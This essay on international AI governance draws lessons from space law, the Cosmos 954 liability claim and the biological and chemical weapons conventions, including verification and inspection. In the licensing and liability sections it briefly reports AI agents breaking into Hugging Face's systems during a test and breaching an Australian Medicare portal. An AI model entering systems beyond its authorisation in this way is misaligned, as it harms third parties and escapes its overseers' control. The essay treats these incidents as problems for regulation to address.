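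Russia's embassy in Berlin called the allegations groundless and said that Russia strictly adheres to the treaty. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, told Cole (2026), in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, that he did not think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit.

Russia would break Article IV by putting a nuclear-armed satellite into orbit, but not by keeping one on the ground. Once the satellite was in orbit, other countries might be unable to prove what was on board. The treaty lets parties visit one another's stations on the Moon on a reciprocal basis, but includes no procedure for checking a satellite. Cotterell describes a joint report in which three think tanks judge such checks feasible but difficult. One option is to invite inspectors before the launch, while they can still get close to the satellite. The Security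 Council is unlikely to require this, because Russia has a veto and used it in 2024 to block a resolution that merely reaffirmed the ban.

### A rule on where AI may be used

The nearest equivalent to Article IV for AI is the 2024 promise by the United States and China to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise allows both countries to build any AI system they like, as long as they do not give it control of that decision. They probably gave up little by promising this, since neither has an obvious reason to let a machine decide.

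A breach would be even harder to detect than one in orbit. Other countries can detect a rocket launch and track the satellite, even if they do not know what it carries. If a government installed an AI model in its nuclear command system, the only sign might be a software update inside a guarded building. The model could also influence a launch decision without making it, for example by filtering the warnings an officer sees. A government could show visitors that two officers must turn their keys before a launch, but it could not easily prove that no AI system had advised them.

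### States answer for their companies

The Outer Space Treaty's rule on private companies was a compromise between the United States, which expected businesses to work in space one day, and the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments there, according to Robison's *Changing Responsibility for a Changing Environment* (2020). Article VI lets companies operate in space, but only with "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state, which also bears international responsibility for what they do.

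Ordinary international law holds governments responsible for much less private conduct than space law does. As Robison explains, a state answers for its own officials, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its control. It also answers for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the students who besieged the US embassy in Tehran, because the government had endorsed and prolonged the siege. Otherwise a government is generally responsible only for its own failures, such as not protecting another state's rights. By contrast, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a government responsible when one of its space companies breaches the treaty, even if the government knew nothing about the breach.

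Governments protect themselves by issuing licences. A growing number of countries have national space laws, all of which require some form of permission, usually with conditions on safe technology, according to von der Dunk in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* (2025). States generally apply this requirement both to launches from their territory and to their own citizens and companies abroad.

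Robison thinks the rule has become too broad now that private companies do so much in space and often work across borders. He would make a state responsible only where it had real control over the company. That might be fairer to governments, but it would also give them a reason not to supervise companies closely, since doing so would make them easier to hold responsible.

The treaty's drafters assumed that governments would understand rockets better than the companies they supervised. Large private operators now employ so many of the best engineers that von der Dunk doubts whether officials can still judge which operators are safe. Governments supervising frontier AI would face this problem from the start.

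### Licensing and supervising AI companies

Klyman and Piliero want states to bear a similar responsibility for their AI companies. A government that accepted this responsibility would first have to decide which activities need a licence. A rocket launch happens once, on a known date, but an AI company trains a model, uses it internally, releases it and then keeps updating it. If a company needed a licence only to release a model, the rule would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test. If it needed one only for training, the regulator would miss abilities the model later gained from better tools.

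A company might therefore need permission at several points, such as before a large training run and before it gives agents access to the internet. To supervise the company after that, the government would need:

- access to the company's records of training runs and of what its agents do;
- reports of serious incidents within a fixed time;
- the power to have a system switched off, and regular drills to check that the company can do it;
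- its own engineers, who can tell whether the company's explanations make sense.

Supervising an AI model is more work than supervising a satellite. Most satellites keep the same hardware for years and take commands from a ground station, so a regulator with authority over the station has considerable control over the satellite. A company can change an AI model every few weeks, and its customers connect the model to their own data and software. Officials could not test every combination, so they would have to examine how the company decides that a change is safe and test some of those decisions themselves.

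It may also be unclear which government is responsible. Suppose a company headquartered in the United States runs its model in a data centre in Norway for a customer in Brazil. If AI law copied the usual test in space law, the United States would be responsible because of the company's nationality and Norway because of the data centre's location. Space law partly avoids this confusion through registration, because under Article VIII the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Governments could likewise assign each closed model to one state.

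Registration would not help much with an open-weight model. A government can examine such a model before the developer publishes it, but it cannot supervise thousands of copies on other people's computers. A country bound by a strict version of Article VI would have to forbid publication or accept responsibility for systems it could not control. If the treaty ended a country's responsibility once a model was public, a company could end both its own supervision and its government's responsibility by publishing the weights.

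A rule making states responsible for their AI companies would place the largest burden on the United States and China, which have the leading developers. In 1967 the Soviet Union could make state responsibility a condition of allowing private companies into space. AI companies are already operating, so a government that wanted such a rule would have to offer the United States and China something else in return.

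### Who pays when a spacecraft causes damage

Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage caused by objects it launches, and the Liability Convention of 1972 sets out the details. The Convention's definitions, reproduced in SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, treat a country as a "launching state" if it launches an object, pays or arranges for someone else to launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. Several countries can therefore be liable for the same satellite, and the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them.

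If a spacecraft causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if nobody was careless. The claimant only has to show that there was damage and that the state's spacecraft caused it. Von der Dunk gives two reasons for this rule. People on the ground may lack the technology to find out why a foreign rocket failed, and lawmakers regarded spaceflight as exceptionally hazardous because it was so close to the limits of engineering.

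Under the Liability Convention, when one spacecraft damages another in space, the launching state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. Two satellite owners are closer in technical knowledge than a satellite owner and a person on the ground. The convention does not define fault, and there is no agreed technical standard for how much care an operator must take. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, collided with a working satellite owned by the American company Iridium, but neither Russia nor the United States is publicly known to have made a claim under the convention.

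The convention deals only with claims between states, so a government that pays for a company's accident must recover the money under its own laws. It can make repayment a condition of the company's licence. The United States also requires licensed operators to arrange insurance up to a limit.

### The Cosmos 954 claim

Canada was the first country to claim compensation from another for a falling spacecraft. The spacecraft, Cosmos 954, was a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, which was legal because a reactor is not a weapon. It broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, some of it radioactive enough to kill.

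Canadian forces and the country's atomic energy board spent months finding and removing the debris. JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), a copy of the documents on the website of Japan's space agency, gives the costs in Canadian dollars:

| | 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 21 April to 15 October 1978 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's costs | 12,048,239.11 | 1,921,904.55 | 13,970,143.66 |
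| Amount Canada claimed | 4,414,348.86 | 1,626,825.84 | 6,041,174.70 |
| Share of costs claimed | 37% | 85% | 43% |

The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, about half of Canada's claim of C$6,041,174.70 and about a fifth of its costs of C$13,970,143.66.

According to Schwartz and Berlin's *After the Fall* (1982), Canada claimed less than half of what it had spent because it left out staff and equipment costs it would have paid anyway. It also did not claim interest or include American help worth about $3 million. Canada and the Soviet Union negotiated over three sessions in 1980 and agreed on a settlement that did not expressly acknowledge any legal liability.

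The cause was easy to prove because one fragment had Cyrillic writing on it and Soviet officials admitted that the debris came from their satellite. The governments had more room to argue over what counted as damage, since the convention covers only death, injury, harm to health and loss of or damage to property. Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making some Canadian land unfit for use. It also claimed that the satellite had violated its sovereignty simply by entering its territory, an argument that Schwartz and Berlin consider extremely weak.

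The Soviet Union did not warn Canada that the satellite was about to come down. Canada asked urgent questions about the reactor on the day of the crash and received the first written answers eight weeks later, on 21 March. Although Canada had a right to compensation, the clean-up crews did not get the information they needed in time.

### Who would pay for harm by an AI company

No treaty like the Liability Convention exists for AI. If an American company's AI agent damaged a hospital's computers in another country, the hospital could sue the company. The hospital's government would have a claim against the United States only if the US government had directed, controlled or adopted the agent's actions, or had failed in a duty of its own. The UN cyber norm on due diligence is voluntary, so it does not itself create such a duty.

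Under an AI version of the 1972 convention, the United States would pay the hospital's government and recover the money from the company. The case for strict liability is similar to that for falling satellites, because the hospital cannot inspect a foreign company's model to find out what went wrong, while the company has the records and chose to run the agent.

A fault rule would be especially hard to apply to an autonomous system. Von der Dunk warns that the basic concepts of space law may no longer work if AI makes its own decisions in space. To find fault, a court would ask whether someone should have foreseen what the system did, and the developer might truthfully say that nobody could have. Under strict liability, the court would not have to decide what was foreseeable.

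The Cosmos settlement suggests that the victim might still be compensated for only part of its costs. Suppose the hospital spends $10 million on recovery, with $6 million going to its own staff's salaries and $4 million to outside help and new equipment. By Canada's method, the hospital's government would claim only the $4 million. If the government settled for half, as Canada did, the hospital would get $2 million. A treaty on AI would need to list the costs that can be claimed, including staff time and income lost while the computers were down.

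It would also need a broader definition of damage. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal caused cross-border harm that might not qualify under the 1972 definition, because nobody died and no equipment broke. If Schwartz and Berlin are right about Canada's sovereignty claim, Australia could not expect much compensation for the intrusion alone. One solution would be a fixed payment for each unauthorised entry by an agent, however small the damage.

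Even under strict liability, the victim would still have to prove the cause. Suppose a developer in one country publishes a model, and a programmer in a second country removes its safeguards. A criminal in a third country then runs the altered model on machines rented from a data centre in a fourth, and uses it to attack a power company in a fifth. A definition as broad as "launching state" might make four governments liable. The developer's government could object that someone else had altered the model, and the data centre's government could say that its company had only rented out machines. Investigators would also have to ask whether the criminal could have carried out the same attack without AI.

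The Cosmos case had none of these complications. Governments conduct or license a few hundred launches a year, and they register most of the objects that reach orbit. Nobody can copy a satellite by downloading it. If part of one falls to Earth, the wreckage usually shows where it came from.

Strict liability would therefore work best for agents that run on their developer's own machines. The developer can monitor such an agent, switch it off, and keep records of what it did. To stop developers from deleting those records or failing to keep them, the treaty could establish a presumption that an agent caused the harm if the victim had evidence of its involvement and the developer could not produce a complete log.

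Insurance would be harder to arrange for frontier AI than for spaceflight. A falling satellite causes damage in one region, whereas a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in thousands of places on the same day. Insurers might refuse to cover a disaster of that size, leaving the government to pay whatever the company could not.

### From space weapons to irresponsible acts

Efforts to ban weapons in space have repeatedly failed over what counts as a weapon. A satellite that can approach another to repair it can also disable it. In 2008 the United States destroyed one of its own failing satellites with a ship-launched interceptor designed to shoot down missiles. A ban on everything able to damage a satellite would rule out useful equipment, but a ban on only purpose-built weapons would be easy to avoid.

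Some governments therefore turned to defining irresponsible acts. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth's surface directly to their target. By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same promise, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. The UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to join them. The pledge covers only destructive tests, so a country that keeps it can still build these missiles and use them in a war.

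UN talks on other irresponsible acts have made less progress. A working group that began in 2022 did not agree on a report, although a smaller group of experts did in 2024, according to Secure World Foundation. Another working group started in April 2025 and spent much of its first session arguing over procedure, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The European Union would go well beyond missile tests. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, says in *Conference on Disarmament* that states should also regard jamming and cyberattacks on space systems as irresponsible when they endanger people or services.

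Russia and China voted against the UN resolution on missile tests. They want a binding treaty against placing weapons in orbit, and point to Golden Dome, an American missile defence plan that includes interceptors in space. The United States, which considers bans on technologies unworkable, argued in October 2025 that the UN should move beyond its narrow focus on such binding measures.

The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 article from an Australian think tank, suggests that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little. The test pledge restrains missile tests of the kind Russia and China have run, and requires the United States to give up little. A ban on orbital weapons would restrict Golden Dome, but it would not by itself stop anyone from firing missiles at satellites from the ground.

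The American commitment is fairly weak. Congress has not made the pledge law, so any administration can drop it. In July 2026 the United States gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour, none of which mentioned the pledge. Congress did impose a binding ban in 1985, on tests against objects in space, for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from them. A year later, President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

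### Why debris makes a breach visible

When a missile destroys a satellite, the wreckage stays in orbit, where other countries can track it without permission from the country that fired the missile. China's 2007 test created more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021, and US Space Command counted more than 1,500 pieces that day. The seven people on the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules.

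Countries also have a reason to comply because debris from a test threatens their own satellites. Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that destructive tests have little military value. The pledge may therefore be another promise that is easy to keep. The United States made it 14 years after last destroying a satellite with a missile. Russia, China and India, the other three countries that have conducted destructive tests, have not joined.

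A country can also develop space weapons without breaking the pledge. It can fire a missile close to a satellite without hitting it, or attack from another satellite. In October 2026 China tested a weapon in orbit, and the Pentagon later confirmed that it knew of the test. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, report that sources told Reuters the test created no dangerous debris. Even if China had made the pledge, it would not have covered this test, because the weapon was already in orbit and was not a missile fired from the ground.

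### Whether AI tests leave a trace

Most AI tests leave nothing like debris. Developers can test on their own computers whether a model can design a toxin or break into a network, and outsiders may see only that a data centre is using electricity. A government that promised not to run such tests could break its promise without anyone noticing. A ban would also be undesirable, since developers need to test for dangerous abilities before releasing a model.

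The closest parallel to debris is a set of published model weights, which anyone can download and test. Governments could pledge that neither they nor their companies would publish a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Laboratories in several countries could check a suspect model without the developer's cooperation. They would first have to agree on a test and a passing score, which is harder than counting pieces of a broken satellite. By the time they found a breach, people might already have copied the file thousands of times.

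Such a pledge would also divide the United States and China, much as the missile pledge has. American companies keep most of their strongest models closed, while Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would therefore burden the United States less than China, and China might ask for limits on closed American models in return.

A pledge about how developers test hacking agents would be closer to the missile pledge. Companies could still build and test such agents, but not on computers connected to the public internet. Outsiders would not see a properly isolated test, but they would also be in little danger from it. If the agents got out, the owners of the networks they entered could find evidence in their logs, as Hugging Face could in July 2026.

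Those logs would not necessarily identify the company. A missile fragment may carry a serial number, but an intruding program can come from a server rented under a false name. Developers could make their tests easier to trace by adding a signed identifier to everything an agent sends, so that a victim could look up the company and contact it. The identifier would help only with accidents, because anyone planning a deliberate attack would remove it.

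## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

Biology and chemistry, like spaceflight, use equipment that can serve peaceful or hostile purposes. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and a pesticide factory has much of the equipment needed to make nerve gas. Governments have still banned biological and chemical weapons outright, by defining a weapon partly by the purpose of the substance.

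The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997. The two bans have similar wording, but only the CWC has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares both conventions with nuclear safeguards, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that coordinates export controls. It concludes that an AI agreement will need robust verification, and its main example of what happens without verification is the BWC.

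### Banning a substance by its purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war but let states keep them. The BWC forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The CWC applies a similar test to toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

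WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that any chemical intended for weapons counts as a chemical weapon, even if it is not on the CWC's lists of dangerous chemicals. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the lists. Waterworks keep tonnes of the gas to disinfect drinking water, and these stocks are legal because both the type and the quantity fit a peaceful use. But an air force that packs the same gas into barrels to drop on a town has made a chemical weapon.

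The criterion can cover new weapons because it does not depend on a list. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the CWC did not yet list that family of poisons, but the weapon was already illegal. CWC members added these agents to the lists in 2019, which changed what states had to declare but not what they could use as a weapon. The BWC likewise covers viruses that have never existed in nature, including those designed with AI, if no peaceful purpose justifies them.

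The general purpose criterion combines a capability rule with a behaviour rule. Whether a state breaks it by possessing something depends on what the state intends to do. Inspectors can measure how much a state holds, but they have to infer its purpose. That is especially hard in defensive research, because scientists developing a vaccine need the live pathogen and may need to study how it spreads through the air.

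### The secret Soviet programme

Britain, which proposed the biological ban in the late 1960s, said verification was not technically possible at the time. The United States had less reason to insist on verification, because the Nixon administration thought biological weapons were militarily useless and had already given them up. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Under the resulting treaty, a state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

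The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972. The following year it set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people and made enormous quantities of anthrax, smallpox and other agents, some of which it prepared for delivery by intercontinental missile.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said it suspected weapons work, but it had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after two of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, defected in 1989 and 1992.

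Wasil and colleagues blame the treaty's lack of verification for this failure. The Sverdlovsk case supports their view, because inspectors could have answered a specific question by visiting one laboratory. They might have found less on routine visits to the rest of Biopreparat, since many of its sites could pass for vaccine plants.

Iraq shows that determined inspectors can uncover a biological programme. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers than any voluntary treaty has. They discovered that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, much more than its hospitals could plausibly need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. The inspectors had applied the "quantities" half of the general purpose criterion, and their evidence came largely from foreign suppliers. But Iraq had lost a war and was under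 sanctions, so it could not simply refuse the inspectors.

### Why the verification protocol failed

In 1987 the BWC's members began exchanging yearly reports on their laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. These reports can reassure other states if a government is honest, but governments can leave things out. In 1991 the members asked experts to examine possible verification measures, and negotiators then spent several years drafting a legally binding protocol.

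The United States rejected the protocol in 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the draft would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". That is, a country could hide weapons work at a site too small or too ordinary for the rules to cover. American drug companies had lobbied against the protocol in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

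The two objections reinforced each other. Honest companies would have borne most of the burden of inspections, while a government hiding a weapons programme might have escaped them. More intrusive inspections would have addressed Mahley's criticism but increased the companies' opposition.

The negotiations required consensus, so the American refusal ended them. *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (CBW Events, 2025), a report by the longtime observer Richard Guthrie, notes that the talks could otherwise have continued, as several delegations wanted.

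### The working group of 2022 to 2026

The BWC's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group is also designing two new bodies, one to review advances in science and the other to help countries use biology for peaceful purposes. These bodies would add to a small institution. The BWC's support unit had three full-time staff when Wasil and colleagues wrote, whereas the OPCW employs roughly 500 people.

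The group failed to agree on its final report in December 2025, when delegates had worked through only about two-thirds of the draft. Three more sessions followed in 2026. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure may overstate how close the group is to success, because the remaining passages include some of the most disputed ones, and no state has to honour its agreement to a part unless every state accepts the whole.

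CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has also questioned references to legally binding verification. Even if the Working Group's report succeeds, it will not create an inspectorate, because the verification passages negotiated in August mostly set out what future discussions should cover.

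The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and had produced no result by the end of its first day. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that a review conference could adopt the recommendations in 2027. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

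President Trump proposed at the UN in September 2025 that AI be used to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and American officials hosted a meeting on the proposal in Geneva that December. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that a senior State Department official attended, but that many aspects of the proposal were unresolved.

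AI could plausibly compare trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and disease reports, and flag patterns that a small staff would miss. It might have detected Iraq's imports sooner. But it could not inspect a laboratory, and a government accused on the basis of an American model's analysis would probably dispute both the data and the model. AI would be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but the BWC has no power to send them.

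### How the chemical convention checks compliance

The CWC adds detailed declaration requirements to its general ban. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons and the places that made them. It must also report on civilian factories, and its duties depend on how easily someone could turn their products into weapons.

| Category | Example | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Very little, mainly research |
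| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a gas used in the First World War | Plastics, in large quantities |
| Other organic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes a year at one site, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Most of the chemical industry |

The threshold in the last row is lower because many nerve agents contain phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. A factory that already handles compounds of these elements is closer to being able to make a weapon.

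The OPCW has typically planned 241 industry inspections a year, and it completed its 3,000th in August 2015 (Diplomat Magazine, 2015). Nearly 5,000 sites are subject to inspection, so the average site would be inspected about once every 20 years, although inspectors visit plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals much more often. Routine inspections therefore work partly by deterrence, since a company does not know whether its factory will be next.

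A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31 states, vote against it within 12 hours. Opponents of an inspection therefore have to gather the votes, whereas in international bodies the accuser usually has to.

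No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so Wasil and colleagues give these inspections too much credit when they count them among the powers that have made the OPCW effective. A government that accuses another and finds nothing loses credibility, may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and can expect a challenge in return. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody has tested whether a hostile state would let inspectors in.

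The convention's greatest success is the destruction of declared weapons. Eight states declared stockpiles, and Russia and the United States held most of the weapons. The United States, the last to finish, destroyed its final declared munition on 7 July 2023. OPCW (2023) reported that 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons were destroyed under verification in total. The work finished 16 years after the convention's original deadline, but it eliminated stockpiles built up over decades. States also declared 97 production facilities, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of most of them.

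### Syria and the limits of enforcement

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. President Bashar al-Assad did so to avert American air strikes, much as China signed the 2015 cyber pledge under threat of sanctions. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but from 2014 onwards the OPCW could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete.

Syrian forces continued their chemical attacks, using sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. The United States launched air strikes after each. Syria needed chlorine to treat its water supply, so inspectors could not have prevented chlorine attacks by removing every cylinder.

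The OPCW can suspend a member's rights, recommend sanctions or refer a case to the Security Council. Russia used its veto there to protect Syria, so the strongest penalty the OPCW itself imposed was the suspension of Syria's voting rights in 2021, a minor loss for a government fighting for survival in a civil war.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let in inspectors, who found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. Syria originally declared 26 locations, but the OPCW suspects about 100 more, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* gives the Syrian ambassador's count of more than 70 munitions, along with ingredients for sarin.

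The search also found hexamine, a stabiliser. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* describes it as a technical signature that tied government forces to the sarin attacks. Investigators can sometimes identify the maker of a chemical weapon from its ingredients and impurities, which makes chemical attacks easier to attribute than hacking.

Syria recovered its vote in July 2026, and Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syrian authorities have since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs. The inspectors had rightly doubted Syria's declaration for 12 years but could not prove it was wrong until the government changed. As in North Korea, inspectors gave warning but had no means of making other governments act on it.

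Enforcement is harder still against a permanent member of the Security Council. The United States has accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council, but that the OPCW had not opened a formal inspection and considered the evidence insufficient. The OPCW later confirmed CS, a tear gas, in samples Ukraine had collected, without saying who used it. The ban on CS also depends on purpose, since police may use it against rioters but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

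### What inspection explains

Each treaty has had a major proven breach by a member, and other allegations remain, even though the CWC has inspections and the BWC does not. Inspection made a clearer difference to how much outsiders knew. The OPCW doubted Syria's declaration within a year or so, while outsiders waited 16 years from the founding of Biopreparat for the first defector to describe it. Inspection also gave states a way to prove that they had destroyed their weapons, so each could disarm without having to trust the others.

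Other differences between the treaties, such as the military value of the weapons they ban, could explain much of what happened. Armies have conventional substitutes for these weapons and can fight through a gas attack in masks and protective suits. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread back to the attacker's own side. Most states may have avoided biological weapons because they did not want them, with or without a treaty, though the Soviet Union evidently did want them.

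The chemical and drug industries also had different interests. Chemical companies helped negotiators design inspections they could accept. The CWC restricts trade in some listed chemicals with countries that have not joined, so membership protected these companies' exports. Drug companies had no similar benefit to offset the risk that a sample might reveal a valuable strain or production method.

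Chemical weapons are also easier to find than biological ones, because armies need them by the tonne and both production and storage leave residues. A biological programme can keep a few vials in a freezer and grow more as needed. The timing also helped the chemical treaty, which governments completed just after the Cold War, when Moscow had begun to accept inspectors on its territory.

Wasil and colleagues are probably right that verification helps, but these two cases cannot show how much. The CWC got inspectors partly because chemical weapons were easy to count and the chemical industry was willing to accept them. A similar inspectorate might achieve less in a field without those advantages.

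### Reading the purpose of an AI system

A ban based on purpose suits a general-purpose technology. States could forbid anyone to build, train or keep an AI system in order to make weapons of mass destruction, without restricting ordinary chatbots or drug-discovery models. The rule would cover techniques not yet invented, and legislators would not have to rewrite it whenever training became cheaper.

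A ban based on an AI system's purpose would be difficult to enforce, because neither the type nor the quantity of AI shows much about what it is for. Hundreds of tonnes of chlorine at an airbase would need an explanation, but a large data centre has an obvious commercial use. An inspector might find a model that its owner had trained further on thousands of papers about how influenza viruses attach to human cells. The owner could be designing a vaccine or a more infectious virus, and the weights might be identical in either case.

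A model's purpose can also change with each request, whereas a rocket filled with sarin has no peaceful use. The model itself would be weaker evidence of purpose than the instructions given to it, the equipment connected to it, the owner's internal messages and the people allowed to use it. A system linked to a list of power stations and software for attacking them would be about as suspicious as an anthrax culture beside an aerosol sprayer.

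Much of the danger comes from AI systems whose developers have no hostile purpose. A company that publishes a capable model to win customers would not break a ban on building models for weapons, even if a terrorist later used the model to make one. The BWC bars states from helping others to acquire biological weapons, but this probably does not cover publishing a general-purpose model. A ban based on purpose would also not cover an AI agent that causes harm nobody intended.

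Combining the general ban with lists that trigger declarations, as the CWC does, would be a partial remedy. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did something similar. Its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the usual one. Like the CWC's lower threshold for compounds of phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, this required more reporting where misuse would take fewer further steps.

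### Inspections that protect trade secrets

Several proposals for verifying AI agreements borrow from the OPCW. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would combine reports from the chips themselves, cloud companies' records of who used them, audits of major data centres, and challenge inspections when a state suspects someone has exceeded a compute limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further and would have countries gather their AI chips at monitored sites, much as CWC members had to declare their weapons factories.

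*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* advises inspecting only the largest clusters of chips. An AI inspectorate that followed this advice would have fewer places to visit than the OPCW. It could visit a few dozen sites several times a year and still carry out fewer inspections than the OPCW's 241 a year. Undeclared sites would be a more serious problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for them with satellite images and information from data-centre suppliers, much as the inspectors in Iraq traced bacterial nutrient.

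The CWC has well-developed methods for protecting secrets during a challenge inspection. The inspected state may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, so an inspector can learn that a sample contains no sarin ingredient without learning what the factory makes. If the state withholds access to something, it must offer another way to resolve the suspicion.

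A data centre could be inspected on the same principle. Software could read the operator's records and report only whether any training run had exceeded the declared size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an AI system might one day do this confidential review. Both sides would have to trust the system, so neither could build it alone. The paper also recommends building AI data centres away from military sites and other computing, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to the inspection.

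AI inspectors would need faster access to a site than chemical inspectors do, because an operator could erase a server's records in minutes. The CWC gives a state up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country to admit them to a challenged site. Chemical traces in soil or drains may survive that long, even if the state tries to clean them up.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. Each day the operator could give inspectors a short digital fingerprint calculated from its logs. The fingerprint would not reveal the logs' contents, but it would no longer match them if someone later altered them. Inspectors would also notice if the operator deleted the logs, because it would have nothing to produce. The fingerprint would not show whether the operator had falsified the logs when it made them, so inspectors would still need to check them against tamper-resistant chips or some physical measurement,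 such as the site's electricity use.

Companies would also need a reason to cooperate. The CWC's trade restrictions are a precedent for O'Keefe's proposal to withhold essential inputs, such as chips, from countries that don't join. Wasil and colleagues mention another incentive, help with peaceful applications, which the OPCW and the IAEA both offer. They also suggest reserving seats on the governing body for leading AI powers, as the OPCW does for states with large chemical industries. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would give the countries with the most to inspect more influence over the inspectors.

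### A norm without inspectors

CBW Events makes the strongest case for the BWC as it stands. For half a century, many commentators have feared that biological weapons would become widespread, but this has not happened. Guthrie gives the convention much of the credit but agrees that it needs more measures. A clear ban lets governments pass criminal laws, refuse suspicious exports and treat a biological weapon as illegitimate before anyone uses it.

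The same could be said of an early ban on AI systems built for mass-casualty weapons. Governments could agree on it before anyone had a way to inspect models, and employees could judge their employer against it. Pasechnik and Alibek exposed a Soviet biological weapons programme that no treaty procedure had uncovered. An AI company's staff can see the instructions, messages and customer records that show what a system is for, so legal protection for those who report a breach would provide some verification even without inspectors.

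However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether states are following a norm or breaking it in secret. In the 1980s the Biological Weapons Convention would have looked successful to anyone who believed Moscow's account of Sverdlovsk, even though the Soviet programme was near its largest. An unverified ban also favours governments that can keep their scientists quiet. States would often be more tempted to cheat on AI rules than they were on the biological weapons ban, because armed forces already value AI for intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

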